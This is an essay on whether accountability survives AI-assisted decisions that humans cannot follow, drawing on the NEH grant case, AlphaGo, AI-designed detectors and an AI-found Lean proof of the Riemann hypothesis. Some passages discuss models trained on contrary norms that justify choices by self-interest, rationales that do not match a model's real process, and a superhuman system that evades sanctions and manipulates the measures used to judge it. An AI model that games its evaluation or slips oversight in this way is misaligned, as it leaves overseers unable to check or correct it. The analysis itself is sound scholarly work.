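# Accountability for AI decisions whose reasoning humans cannot follow

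## What does it mean to answer for a decision?

Accountability means that people who hold power over others must explain their use of it to someone able to judge the explanation. Courts, parliaments, auditors and professional bodies all depend on it, and they mostly assume that whoever made a decision can say why. But AI systems now find game moves that nobody foresaw, propose scientific designs and write proofs millions of lines long, and the people who act on these results often cannot follow the reasoning behind them. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can still answer for a decision based on such results, and about what an answer would have to contain.

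Officials have already had to explain themselves in court after acting on a chatbot's output. In 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholarship and museums, cancelled large numbers of grants. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, oversaw the cuts. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to court filings, they used ChatGPT to decide which grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Four associations of scholars and writers sued. Both men testified under oath in January 2026, and the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has published the transcripts.

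One of the two, Justin Fox, testified that he had given ChatGPT no definition of DEI. He "did not have the slightest idea how ChatGPT understood the term", according to the ruling, which Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* quotes. He also had not asked it to consider a project's purpose, method or scholarly substance. Judge Colleen McMahon held the terminations unlawful. She also found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end, though no statute gave them that authority, according to the SDNY Blog, which follows the federal court in Manhattan. So the officials made the decision, but Fox could say little about why a given project counted as DEI beyond what ChatGPT had returned.

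### Actors, forums and reasons

Writers on AI often borrow their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify some conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The process has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what happened and, especially if something went wrong, explains and justifies it. The forum then questions the actor and can challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a wrecked career. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes giving an account from volunteering information.

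The forum need not be the actor's boss. A court can judge officials it did not appoint, and a professional body can discipline a doctor who works for somebody else. But this definition does require a forum, so transparency alone does not amount to accountability. An agency may publish a document that no one ever examines, and a company could publish every number inside an AI model without answering to anyone.

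By this measure the NEH case went rather well, except that Fox's account was weak. He testified, the lawyers had a chance to question him, and the judge ruled against the government.

Bovens links the word "answerability" to the questioning stage, while *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later study in the same tradition, uses it for the opening stage, the duty to give reasons. In both uses, an answerable person is open to a legitimate demand for reasons and to somebody's judgement of them.

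Some moral philosophers, most famously T. M. Scanlon, define responsibility in terms of that exposure. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, objected that answerability is only one of three kinds of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, attributability in this view concerns a person's character, accountability their regard for others, and answerability their judgements about what is worth doing. Smith (2012) replied that answerability is the only kind, and that to be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to demands to justify it. On Smith's view, people aren't responsible for their height, because it makes sense to ask what caused it but not to ask them to justify it. The two philosophers disagree about hard cases, such as a mother who keeps loving a son she judges worthless. But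 both accept that people answer for conduct that reflects their judgements, such as cancelling a grant.

In *Answerability Without Answers* (2014), to answer is to offer reasons that at least purport to justify. A poor reason therefore still counts as an answer, though the forum can reject it. "The system advised it" is also an answer, but it justifies the decision only if it was right to follow the system, which is a separate question from whether it was right to end this grant.

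First-order reasons bear on the decision itself, such as what a project studies or why a treatment suits a patient, while reasons to rely are grounds for trusting the source of a conclusion. In 2016, for example, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people would get, which assessors had previously decided at their own discretion. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that a spokesperson defended the change by saying the new assessment was "much more objective". That is a reason to rely, though a contested one, since recipients pointed to a lack of evidence that the old system was biased. A woman who asks why her own hours have fallen wants to know what about her condition calls for fewer, which would be a first-order reason.

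People can have good reasons to rely on a decision without following the reasoning behind it. Patients accept a surgeon's advice because of the surgeon's training and results, and would be foolish to insist on following every step. The philosopher Joseph Raz applied a similar idea to legitimate authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarizes his view as holding that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have, and that they need not understand its reasoning but must be able to assess its track record.

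Fox was in a poor position to offer either kind. He had not asked for an assessment of what the projects were about, and he could hardly vouch for how well ChatGPT applied the criterion without knowing how it had interpreted it. The NEH case is also an easy one, because the grant files were available to read.

### Asking the system and asking the people

One can demand reasons from the AI system or from the people around it: those who built it, those who chose to deploy it, and the official who did what it recommended. Discussions of "accountable AI" often fail to distinguish the two. A chatbot that has flagged a grant will produce a paragraph of reasons on request and can be questioned further. But it has no job to lose and no money to pay a fine, so it cannot face the consequences in Bovens's definition.

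In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose stated rationale auditors can study, but they say they are not suggesting that it is a moral agent. To test the idea, they further trained three fairly small models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, using the original rules for one version of each model and deliberately contrary rules for another. Then they posed dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret that a user was keeping from a partner. Models trained on the contrary rules tended to justify their choices by self-interest, whereas the unmodified models had appealed to safety. Changing the models' standing instructions could suppress this pattern or bring it out.

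The researchers planted the bad rules on purpose, so their experiment doesn't measure how often this happens by accident. Still, the reasons the model gave depended on choices people made about data, training and instructions. Questioning the model can help trace those choices, but it cannot replace questioning the people who made them.

A further difficulty is that a rationale may not match what produced the output. Nguyen and colleagues concede this, but reply that a forum always judges the explanation it gets and never the hidden process. That is true enough of human witnesses, but a witness who invents a reason under oath risks a penalty.

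British law gives people different rights depending on whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since February 2026 people have had specific rights over significant decisions that use their personal data and rest solely on automated processing. They can demand information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. Someone harmed by such a decision has to rely on older duties, including the official's duty to inquire, which Huq discusses. Human involvement thus gives the citizen a person to question but removes some of the rights that apply to fully automated decisions.

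### How reasons get out of reach

Philosophers of science met this problem in computer simulations, which are programs that calculate how something like a fluid or a population will behave. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to someone at a given moment if they do not then know every epistemically relevant element of it (roughly, the steps that bear on whether its result is justified). The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to them if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know every such element. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

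On this definition, a system is opaque to a particular person, and it matters to whom. For Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, that person is the decision-maker or responsible agent, who cannot survey the steps in time. One reader objected that refrigerators and pasteurised milk would then be opaque too. Another replied that the test is whether the relevant experts can trace a failure to its cause, which they usually can with a refrigerator. Schliesser fears that they often cannot with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Investigators may establish that a model's output contributed to a disaster and still be unsure which instructions or internal states produced that output.

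Rost also distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Opaque reasoning is inaccessible because people lack the tools to inspect it, and research into the inner workings of models may supply them. Incomprehensible reasoning involves operations that human minds could not follow even with full access. A process can be essentially opaque, in Humphreys's stronger sense, without being incomprehensible. For example, a simulation might consist only of additions and multiplications that a schoolchild could check individually, and still be essentially opaque because there are far too many of them.

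How to deal with opacity depends on its source, a point that *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* credits to Jenna Burrell's 2016 work on machine learning. At least four situations need different treatment.

| The reasons are | What this looks like | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Somebody has the reasons and keeps them back, as the maker of the risk-scoring tool in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case, did by claiming a trade secret | Disclosure, under a contract or a court order if need be |
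| Too long to survey | People could follow any single step but not all of them, as with a long simulation made up of simple sums | More time, many readers sharing the work, or a shorter version |
| Built on concepts people lack but could learn | The steps are in plain view and mean nothing until someone has the right ideas | Teaching, or research that works the concepts out |
| Beyond any human mind | People with full access, unlimited time and expert help would still fail to follow | No cure on the human side, only substitutes such as evidence of reliability |

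Reasoning that people cannot follow because they lack the concepts is easy to confuse with reasoning that is too long. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. A reader could go through all of the huge amount of tape it produced without recognising turbulence or temperature. More time would not help, because the reader needs the idea of temperature.

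Reasons that are withheld, too long or unfamiliar are opaque, but people could still understand them. The person asking for the reasons may be unable to tell whether they are in one of these situations or facing a system that is truly incomprehensible. A vendor with a baffling model can reply that it is too complex to explain, but a vendor with a trade secret can say the same and has a motive to. Sorting cases by what people lack may also miss some. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the people looking, whether in their skill, their working practices or their nature. If so, better training for overseers will not always help, and designers may have to change the system.

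### Three answers

Suppose an official does everything that Fox did not. She defines the criterion, reads the file and tests the system on old cases, but still cannot follow why it recommends what it does. People have given three different answers about what then happens to accountability.

The bleakest view is that accountability collapses. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), writes that even a statistically optimal decision can be an injustice "if no one can explain it, contest it, or answer for it". Rost explains how accountability could collapse by comparing AI systems with central banks. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning and still answer to legislators, who can see whether inflation hit the target and can replace the bank's leaders if it did not. If one check is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that when an AI system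 is far more capable than its overseers, every check depends on their ability to evaluate its performance, so all the checks weaken together.

On another view, answering for a decision means showing how often the system has been right, and who checked this conclusion and by what method, rather than giving first-order reasons for it. Science has a precedent for this. Schliesser (2026) recalls in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that physicists went on using Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result by repeated random sampling, even when the workings were in practice inscrutable. The same essay cautions that at the frontier of research, an answer without steps people can survey is fragile, and somebody very skilled has to check it.

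Alternatively, accountability might survive, but only with help from AI. Marwala, though pessimistic about unexplained decisions, also thinks that AI powerful enough to make consequential decisions is powerful enough to scrutinise them. The official could use other AI systems to search the recommendation for errors, explain unfamiliar concepts in terms she can learn, and answer her questions until she understands the first-order reasons well enough to defend them herself.

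## Are there AI decisions that no human can follow?

An official who cannot follow an AI's recommendation may find a colleague who can, or may understand it herself after a month's work. Her problem is much more serious if nobody could ever follow it. Experts eventually understood most of the best-known AI results that had baffled them, though it took them anywhere from minutes to years.

### A move in Go

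In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long believed that making such a move so early gives away too much territory along the side. The professionals commentating in English found it very strange, and one of them at first took it for a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied. He lost the game, and the match four games to one.

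Everyone knew the rules and could see the stone, but nobody could follow why it had been played there. AlphaGo picked moves by combining a neural network that suggested candidates, another that estimated who was winning, and a search through possible continuations. Its developers checked the numbers and found that the network trained to imitate human players had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. They could confirm from this that the move was unusual, but not learn why it was good.

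People grasped the purpose fairly quickly. Fan Hui, the European champion, was watching in Seoul and also found the move odd, but within minutes he began to see how it worked with stones AlphaGo had already played. Commentators came to explain the move as giving up territory at the edge for influence over the centre. Professionals as a whole took longer to learn from such play. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who studied professional games from before and after the match, found that human moves improved markedly only about eighteen months later, when free programs let players see which continuations a machine was considering. More than half of the improvement came from moves that differed from the program's choice, so the players were not merely memorising.

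But nobody has traced how the numbers inside AlphaGo's networks added up to that move. People came to understand why the move was good, which is a first-order reason, and a player defending the move to a teammate would need only that reason.

### Designs that worked before anyone could explain them

Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space by sending laser light down arms several kilometres long and comparing the beams when they return. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Physical Review X, 2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used an algorithm to search for better layouts. They described a very general arrangement of lasers and mirrors with a long list of adjustable numbers, such as how reflective each mirror is and how far apart the parts are. The algorithm started from many random settings and improved each one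 step by step. In simulation, its best designs could survey up to fifty times as much of the universe as the best human designs.

Physicists knew every part in these designs and could calculate what the whole would do, but they could not see why it would behave that way. Adhikari later told Quanta Magazine that the early outputs were a mess, with no sense of symmetry, and that he would have called them ridiculous if a student had brought them to him. The team had to remove the superfluous parts and then spent months working out how the rest functioned. In one design the algorithm had added a ring, kilometres long, in which light circulated before reaching the detector. The ring reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but experimenters had never taken up. So the idea the physicists needed to understand this design was already in the human literature.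 The team also released fifty designs for others to study, which suggests they thought there was more to learn from them.

Wireless chips are a harder case. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and colleagues in India published a new way to design them in Nature Communications at the end of 2024. Engineers normally assemble the metal structures that guide radio signals from known shapes such as coils and lines. Sengupta's group instead divided the surface into small squares, each either metal or empty, and trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of squares would behave. A search program could then try huge numbers of patterns without running a slow physical simulation of each. The resulting layouts look random, rather like QR codes. The group built and measured several, and they performed very well. Sengupta said in Princeton's announcement that humans cannot really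 understand the layouts, and that designers still have to correct the software's errors.

"Cannot" is probably too strong here. The equations that govern the chip are more than 150 years old, and a simulation will show where the currents run. No one has much reason to look for a deeper explanation, because the chip can be tested on a bench. There may also be no deeper explanation to find. A pattern might work because thousands of small effects happen to add up, with no principle that summarises them. In that case, no mind, human or otherwise, could understand the chip except by doing the calculation.

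### Seventeen million lines of proof

The mathematician and writer Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematics may now have had its own move 37. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. The zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

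The release consisted of a four-page announcement and 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is likely more Lean than people have ever written. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the files contained any comments. Cutts (2026) estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* that just reading the lines at the pace of ordinary prose would take more than 13 years of full working days.

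Alpöge decided not to publish the unreadable paper he could have generated. He wrote that posting it would be "obviously inappropriate" and gave its length as over 250,000 pages, a number he later called a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge added that most of it was probably unnecessary.

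Alpöge could not have talked anyone through the whole argument either. He had steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He acknowledged that he had yet to master much of the mathematics involved. The suggestion of Claude's that he found most astonishing was to chain together theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes up to some number X, the chain was to be about √X lifts long.

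On the day the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was released, nobody could follow it from end to end, including its discoverer. Mathematicians soon knew it was correct because the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, based on several independent computer checks.

They also began to read it at once, with AI's help. The illustrated atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), from a reading project by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into 14 components and condenses it to three steps:

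1. A certain sum over the primes never rises much above the square root of x, at any point x in some very long stretches of the number line. These stretches run from Y to Y to the power 3/2, and there are suitable values of Y as large as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make the primes fluctuate so strongly that the sum would have to break this limit. So there are no zeros to the right.
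3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

A student of number theory could follow the last two steps, at least in outline. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of theta lifts and advanced methods from several other fields.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version a day later, both written with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and some supporting estimates. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which also leaves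 out the hard arithmetic bound. After twelve days, people could explain how the proof ends and what it has to establish first, but were still working out how it establishes that.

That is fast for a result of this size, and interest was high. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss the proof.

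Mathematicians have absorbed smaller AI results more quickly. In August 2026 Claude showed that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line and are simple, meaning that none counts twice. According to Anthropic, this time Claude wrote up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work. By September the number theorist Youness Lamzouri had a new proof of the same result, which *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites.

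Bad writing also accounts for some of the difficulty. In October OpenAI released a batch of AI-written proofs, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to many problems. theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on a social network for mathematicians, relayed one reader's complaint that even experts found most of the papers hard to read. The reader also said that a colleague had asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

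### Length and depth

Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and other colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. They removed more than 99.5% of the original. Jay reports that the first version took 21 hours to process on a powerful rented machine, while the new one takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer.

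Sernau's team had to reorganise the argument to get there, because deleting unused material would not have been enough. Volunteers who tried deletion with automatic tools could cut only about 8%, according to Jay, and their reduced version never ran. A wider community effort had trimmed about a fifth by 26 November, according to *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026). The final stretch of the original took up only 6.6% of the lines. The rest built tools for it, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean.

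So the 17 million lines mostly reflected how Alpöge and Claude had worked, in a hurry and with no reader in mind, rather than the depth of the idea. Similarly, Paolo Ruffini's nearly complete proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, published in 1799, ran to some 500 pages, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824.

A short proof can still be hard to follow, however. Sernau's team also released a readable edition, with more explanation and a clearer structure, and its code is about four times as long as the compact edition's. The hard part is still hard in both. Dehaye, a mathematician who had been working on a shorter version himself, wrote on 27 November that contributors had made more than 2,000 further edits to the readable edition without making it noticeably shorter. He suspected that shrinking it again would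 take a bigger idea, though there had been only two days to find one.

OpenAI's proofs are similarly loose, which makes them harder to follow than they need to be. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 of the company's Lean projects with mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, which is largely written by people. A proof that repeats a piece of reasoning can be shortened by proving that piece once, as a separate lemma, and then citing it. Aryal calculated that OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible shortening of this kind, compared with 73% for mathlib. Part of the gap comes from automatic tools, which OpenAI's proofs use heavily, but among proofs that call no such tools the figures were still 55% and 86%. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of mathlib's, the intermediate claims made the whole proof longer than it would have been without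 them.

Sometimes, though, a proof is long because the right concept is missing, and logicians have shown that this can make it enormously longer. Kurt Gödel announced the basic result, now known as his speed-up theorem, in 1936. If one system of axioms is stronger than another in the right way, it proves things that the weaker system cannot, and it also gives far shorter proofs of some things that both can prove. For any rate of growth that a computer could calculate, however steep, there are theorems whose shortest proof in the weaker system exceeds their shortest proof in the stronger one by more than that.

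One illustration is a sentence about a system S that amounts to "S has no proof of this sentence shorter than a trillion trillion symbols". If S had a proof that short, it could check that proof and so also refute the sentence, contradicting itself. So if S is consistent, the sentence is true. S can prove it by going through every shorter string of symbols and finding that none is a proof, but that proof would be too long for anyone to read. Someone allowed to assume that S is consistent can prove the sentence in a few lines, as this paragraph does.

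The philosopher George Boolos gave a less artificial example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). Suppose the number 1 has some property, and whenever a number has the property, the next number does too. Then a certain gigantic number, defined by a few short equations, also has it. The shortest proof that refers only to individual numbers has more symbols than the universe has room for, but a proof that can also refer to sets of numbers fits on a page or so.

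A new concept may therefore be enough to make an unreadable proof readable. The theorem doesn't guarantee this in any particular case, because it shows only that such proofs exist. It also means that an AI system might find a short argument that relies on concepts people haven't learned, and that a translation into familiar terms might be too long for anyone to read. People would then have to learn the concepts or do without the reasons.

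The Riemann proof does not seem to be like that. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it needs only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not depend on a stronger system. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls the mathematician Terence Tao saying in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, Zador writes, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador admits to not being a mathematician, and Alpöge thought that some of the ideas were new and startling. But number theorists are used to learning new ideas within known fields.

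### Could some reasons be closed to human minds?

Some philosophers think that people will never be able to answer certain questions, however much help they get. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, so it would be odd if no other kind of mind could grasp things that people cannot. McGinn held, for example, that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot grasp that property by introspection, which shows them only experiences, or by studying the brain, which shows them only tissue.

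In the 1970s, Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people may hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond their reach. He argues that the inborn structure that lets a child learn a language from little evidence must also make other things hard or impossible to learn, just as the genes that give an embryo arms prevent it from growing wings. In one of his examples, a rat can learn many mazes but never one that requires a turn at every prime number, because it has no concept of prime numbers.

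The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Unlike rats, people can invent notations and build computers. He reasons that a person with tools, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other physical system can. Another mind could be faster than ours or hold more at once, but people can make up both differences with machines. He thinks that believing in an explanation forever beyond us is no better than believing in the supernatural.

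The argument has a gap, because being able to run any program is different from being able to understand its result. With enough paper and a long enough life, a clerk could do by hand every calculation that Claude performed to reach the Riemann proof, and understand none of it. Deutsch can reply that understanding means creating explanations, which people can do but the clerk is not doing, and that no one has found a limit to this ability. Given the record so far, it is reasonable to bet that there is no limit, but this no longer follows from facts about computers.

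The AI cases somewhat support Deutsch's view, since none of them looks beyond human understanding in the way a prime-number maze is beyond a rat's. People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but mathematicians are now working their way through the AI's proof. People came to understand the detector designs after months of study, and move 37 after an evening's. Only the chips remain largely unexplained, and they may have no explanation of the kind people want.

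But these are weak tests of McGinn's view. AlphaGo learned first from human games and Claude from human writing, physicists chose the parts that the detector algorithm could use, and a Lean proof has to define every notion it uses, step by step, from ones that people wrote down. We should not expect to find concepts closed to humans in these cases. A better place to look would be a system that had learned mostly from its own experience and did not need to express its conclusions in a human language. McGinn and Chomsky could also be wrong about every one of these cases and still be right about consciousness.

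People's failure to understand something doesn't by itself show that they never will. The best available evidence would be that capable people had tried for years, with full access and good AI help, and made no headway at all. None of the cases here comes close. A vendor or agency that calls its system's reasoning beyond human understanding can usually show only that nobody has understood it yet, and quite possibly nobody has tried.

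However, Deutsch's "in principle" is of limited use to someone who needs reasons by a certain date. Lee had limited time on the clock. The woman in Arkansas whose care hours fell needed to know why within weeks, and no group of experts was going to spend evenings studying her file. Reasons that people could work out with enough effort will often stay unknown in ordinary decisions, because the people with the skill to examine a decision have little stake in it, however much it matters to the person affected.

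## Must whoever demands an account be able to assess the reasons?

People who demand an account of a decision usually know less about it than whoever made it, and they may be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Some philosophers and lawyers think this makes the demand a mere formality. Others reply that people who know little medicine or economics routinely hold doctors and central bankers to account.

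Demanding a reason, understanding it and assessing it have different requirements. Anyone with a legitimate claim to an answer can demand one. A patient has that claim because the body is hers, and a parliamentary committee has it because of its office. To understand the reason, the patient must grasp what the expert is saying and how it bears on the decision. To assess it, she must be able to tell whether it is true and whether it is enough to justify the decision. If her surgeon says that a tumour can't be removed because it lies too close to an artery, she may understand this but have no way to assess it.

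Assessing a reason doesn't always take expertise, though. The Verge reported that when an algorithm was setting home-care hours in Arkansas, an assessor recorded that one recipient had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. People can see what is wrong with that without knowing statistics, but only if someone discloses it.

### Why the listener might need to judge

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a set of excerpts from her BBC lectures, that Britain had adopted the wrong kind of accountability. Governments were judging schools and hospitals by whatever was easy to measure, so schools had a reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers, and hospitals had a reason to favour the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest. O'Neill wanted "intelligent accountability", in which professionals would describe their successes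 and failures to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, who would then give a "substantive and knowledgeable independent judgement".

This doesn't require everyone to be knowledgeable, because the assessors report to the rest of us. But O'Neill also thinks the rest of us need something we can use. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she described accountability as a source of second-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well people do their jobs, and complained that non-experts often cannot understand it. Her example was the medical consent form, which patients sign without being able to follow it. The signature protects the hospital from liability but doesn't inform anyone.

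The legal scholar Scott Brewer went further in the Yale Law Journal in 1998. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon 2018) explains that Brewer thinks judges and jurors who cannot assess scientific testimony are, when experts contradict each other, in much the same position as a court that tosses a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red. The court would be right about half the time, but nobody should accept its verdict, because it would be right only by accident. Judges and jurors can second-guess the science, but they are not equipped to do so. They can look for general failures of logic, but few of an expert's mistakes are obvious enough for a layperson to catch. They can go by the expert's manner, but that has no particular connection with being right. Or they can compare credentials, but they need to know which ones count, and both sides often have good ones. Brewer concludes that when the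 experts are sincere and about equally well qualified, a non-expert will on average choose no better than a coin would. His remedy is to put legal authority and scientific competence in the same person.

American judges already have to assess experts' reasoning to some extent. Since 1993 the Supreme Court has required federal judges to decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into amateur scientists. Beecher-Monas (2000) argued in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process* that many judges ignore the science instead.

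Brewer's conclusion applies mainly to evenly matched experts, since a layperson might do quite well at telling a scientist from a crank. But with AI, evenly matched experts may be the normal case, because two systems that give opposite advice can write equally fluently and have equally good exam results. Dillon agrees with Brewer that whoever decides a scientific question needs scientific expertise, but thinks a court can have it even if no individual judge does. He proposes an office of scientists within the federal judiciary, who would settle some scientific questions before trial and testify about others during it.

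John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, an idea he called public reason. Citizens can't accept or reject a justification they can't evaluate. Rost contrasts a judge's 200-page opinion, which a diligent enough citizen could follow, with a decision that depends on mental operations no human can perform, however diligent. Even a guarantee that the decision was correct would not make it legitimate, because, as the philosopher David Estlund has argued, knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

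Rawls meant public reason to govern constitutional essentials and basic justice, and he let citizens appeal to uncontroversial findings of science, which hardly any of them have checked. So public reason leaves some room to rely on experts, and perhaps on AI, about matters of fact, but much less room for hidden value judgements. People in Arkansas could take it on trust that patients with a certain condition need longer to wash, but they are entitled to argue about whether the state should give those patients priority over others. If a system's recommendation combined facts and value judgements in a way that no one could separate, it would fail Rawls's test even if every fact in it was right.

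A forum that passes judgement may also blame someone. Philosophers who ask who has the standing to blame have mostly discussed hypocrites and accomplices. G. A. Cohen, for example, asked in 2006 why people who have done the same thing themselves, or helped to bring it about, are in no position to condemn it, even when they are right that it was wrong. A forum that cannot judge the reasons may be neither hypocritical nor complicit, but it may be mistaken. D. Justin Coates argued in *The Epistemic Norm of Blame* (2016) that blaming people is inappropriate unless it is reasonable to believe that they are responsible. A legislator who could not understand an official's defence would struggle to meet that standard alone, but she could meet it after hearing from an expert whom she has good grounds to believe. She doesn't have to meet it before she asks for reasons, since people demand them partly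 to find out whether anybody is to blame.

### When every check needs the same ability

Legislators are not usually economists, but they have several ways to hold a central bank accountable. The bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences, its governor has to testify, and politicians choose the next governor. If the minutes are uninformative, legislators can press the governor in person, and if the governor is evasive, they can appoint somebody else. So a weakness in transparency need not weaken answerability or sanctions. Rost argues that these checks are independent only because legislators can still partly evaluate monetary policy. They have staff economists and can see whether inflation hit its target.

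Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with limited powers to govern. Its overseers could publish its workings and still be unable to interpret them. The system could testify, but the legislature would have to evaluate justifications it might not understand. Rost considers sanctions the easiest of the three checks to provide, but they work only if the system cannot get around them. Overseers who could not evaluate its performance would also hardly know when to apply them. All three checks depend on humans being able to evaluate the system, so if they can't, all three fail.

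Judging the system by its results does not clearly solve this. The system might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also predict which measures people would use to judge it, and influence those measures. Someone would then have to decide whether the measures still captured what people cared about, and the system might be the only one able to tell.

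This conclusion depends heavily on assuming a single system that outperforms everyone at everything relevant. Rost concedes that several systems checking one another might change the analysis. Today's AI is much more uneven in ability, and a person who could never have found a proof that an AI found may still notice that a chatbot has confused two patients.

Checks can also fail together without any superintelligence. A small agency might buy a risk-scoring tool that no one on its staff can evaluate. Its public reports would repeat the vendor's figures, its officials would pass the vendor's answers on to legislators, and they would consult the vendor's own study when the contract came up for renewal. Public reporting, legislative oversight and contract review would then all depend on the vendor's claims.

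### Holding experts to account without being one

*Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* recounts that in 1901 Learned Hand, later a celebrated American judge, asked how jurors could decide between experts who were there only because the jurors could not judge the matter themselves. Courts have continued to use juries and experts despite this difficulty.

In practice, non-experts can do a good deal to hold experts to account without assessing their first-order reasons. A patient can ask how often the surgeon has done this operation, what the alternatives are and what would change the surgeon's mind. She can notice if the answers shift, get a second opinion, and complain to a professional body. In effect, she gets other doctors to assess the surgeon's reasons for her.

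A forum can delegate in the same way. Cheng's *The Consensus Rule* proposes that courts stop asking whether a drug causes a disease and instead ask whether the scientific community believes it does. A jury is more likely to answer that question correctly, and the rule leaves the science to people who can do it.

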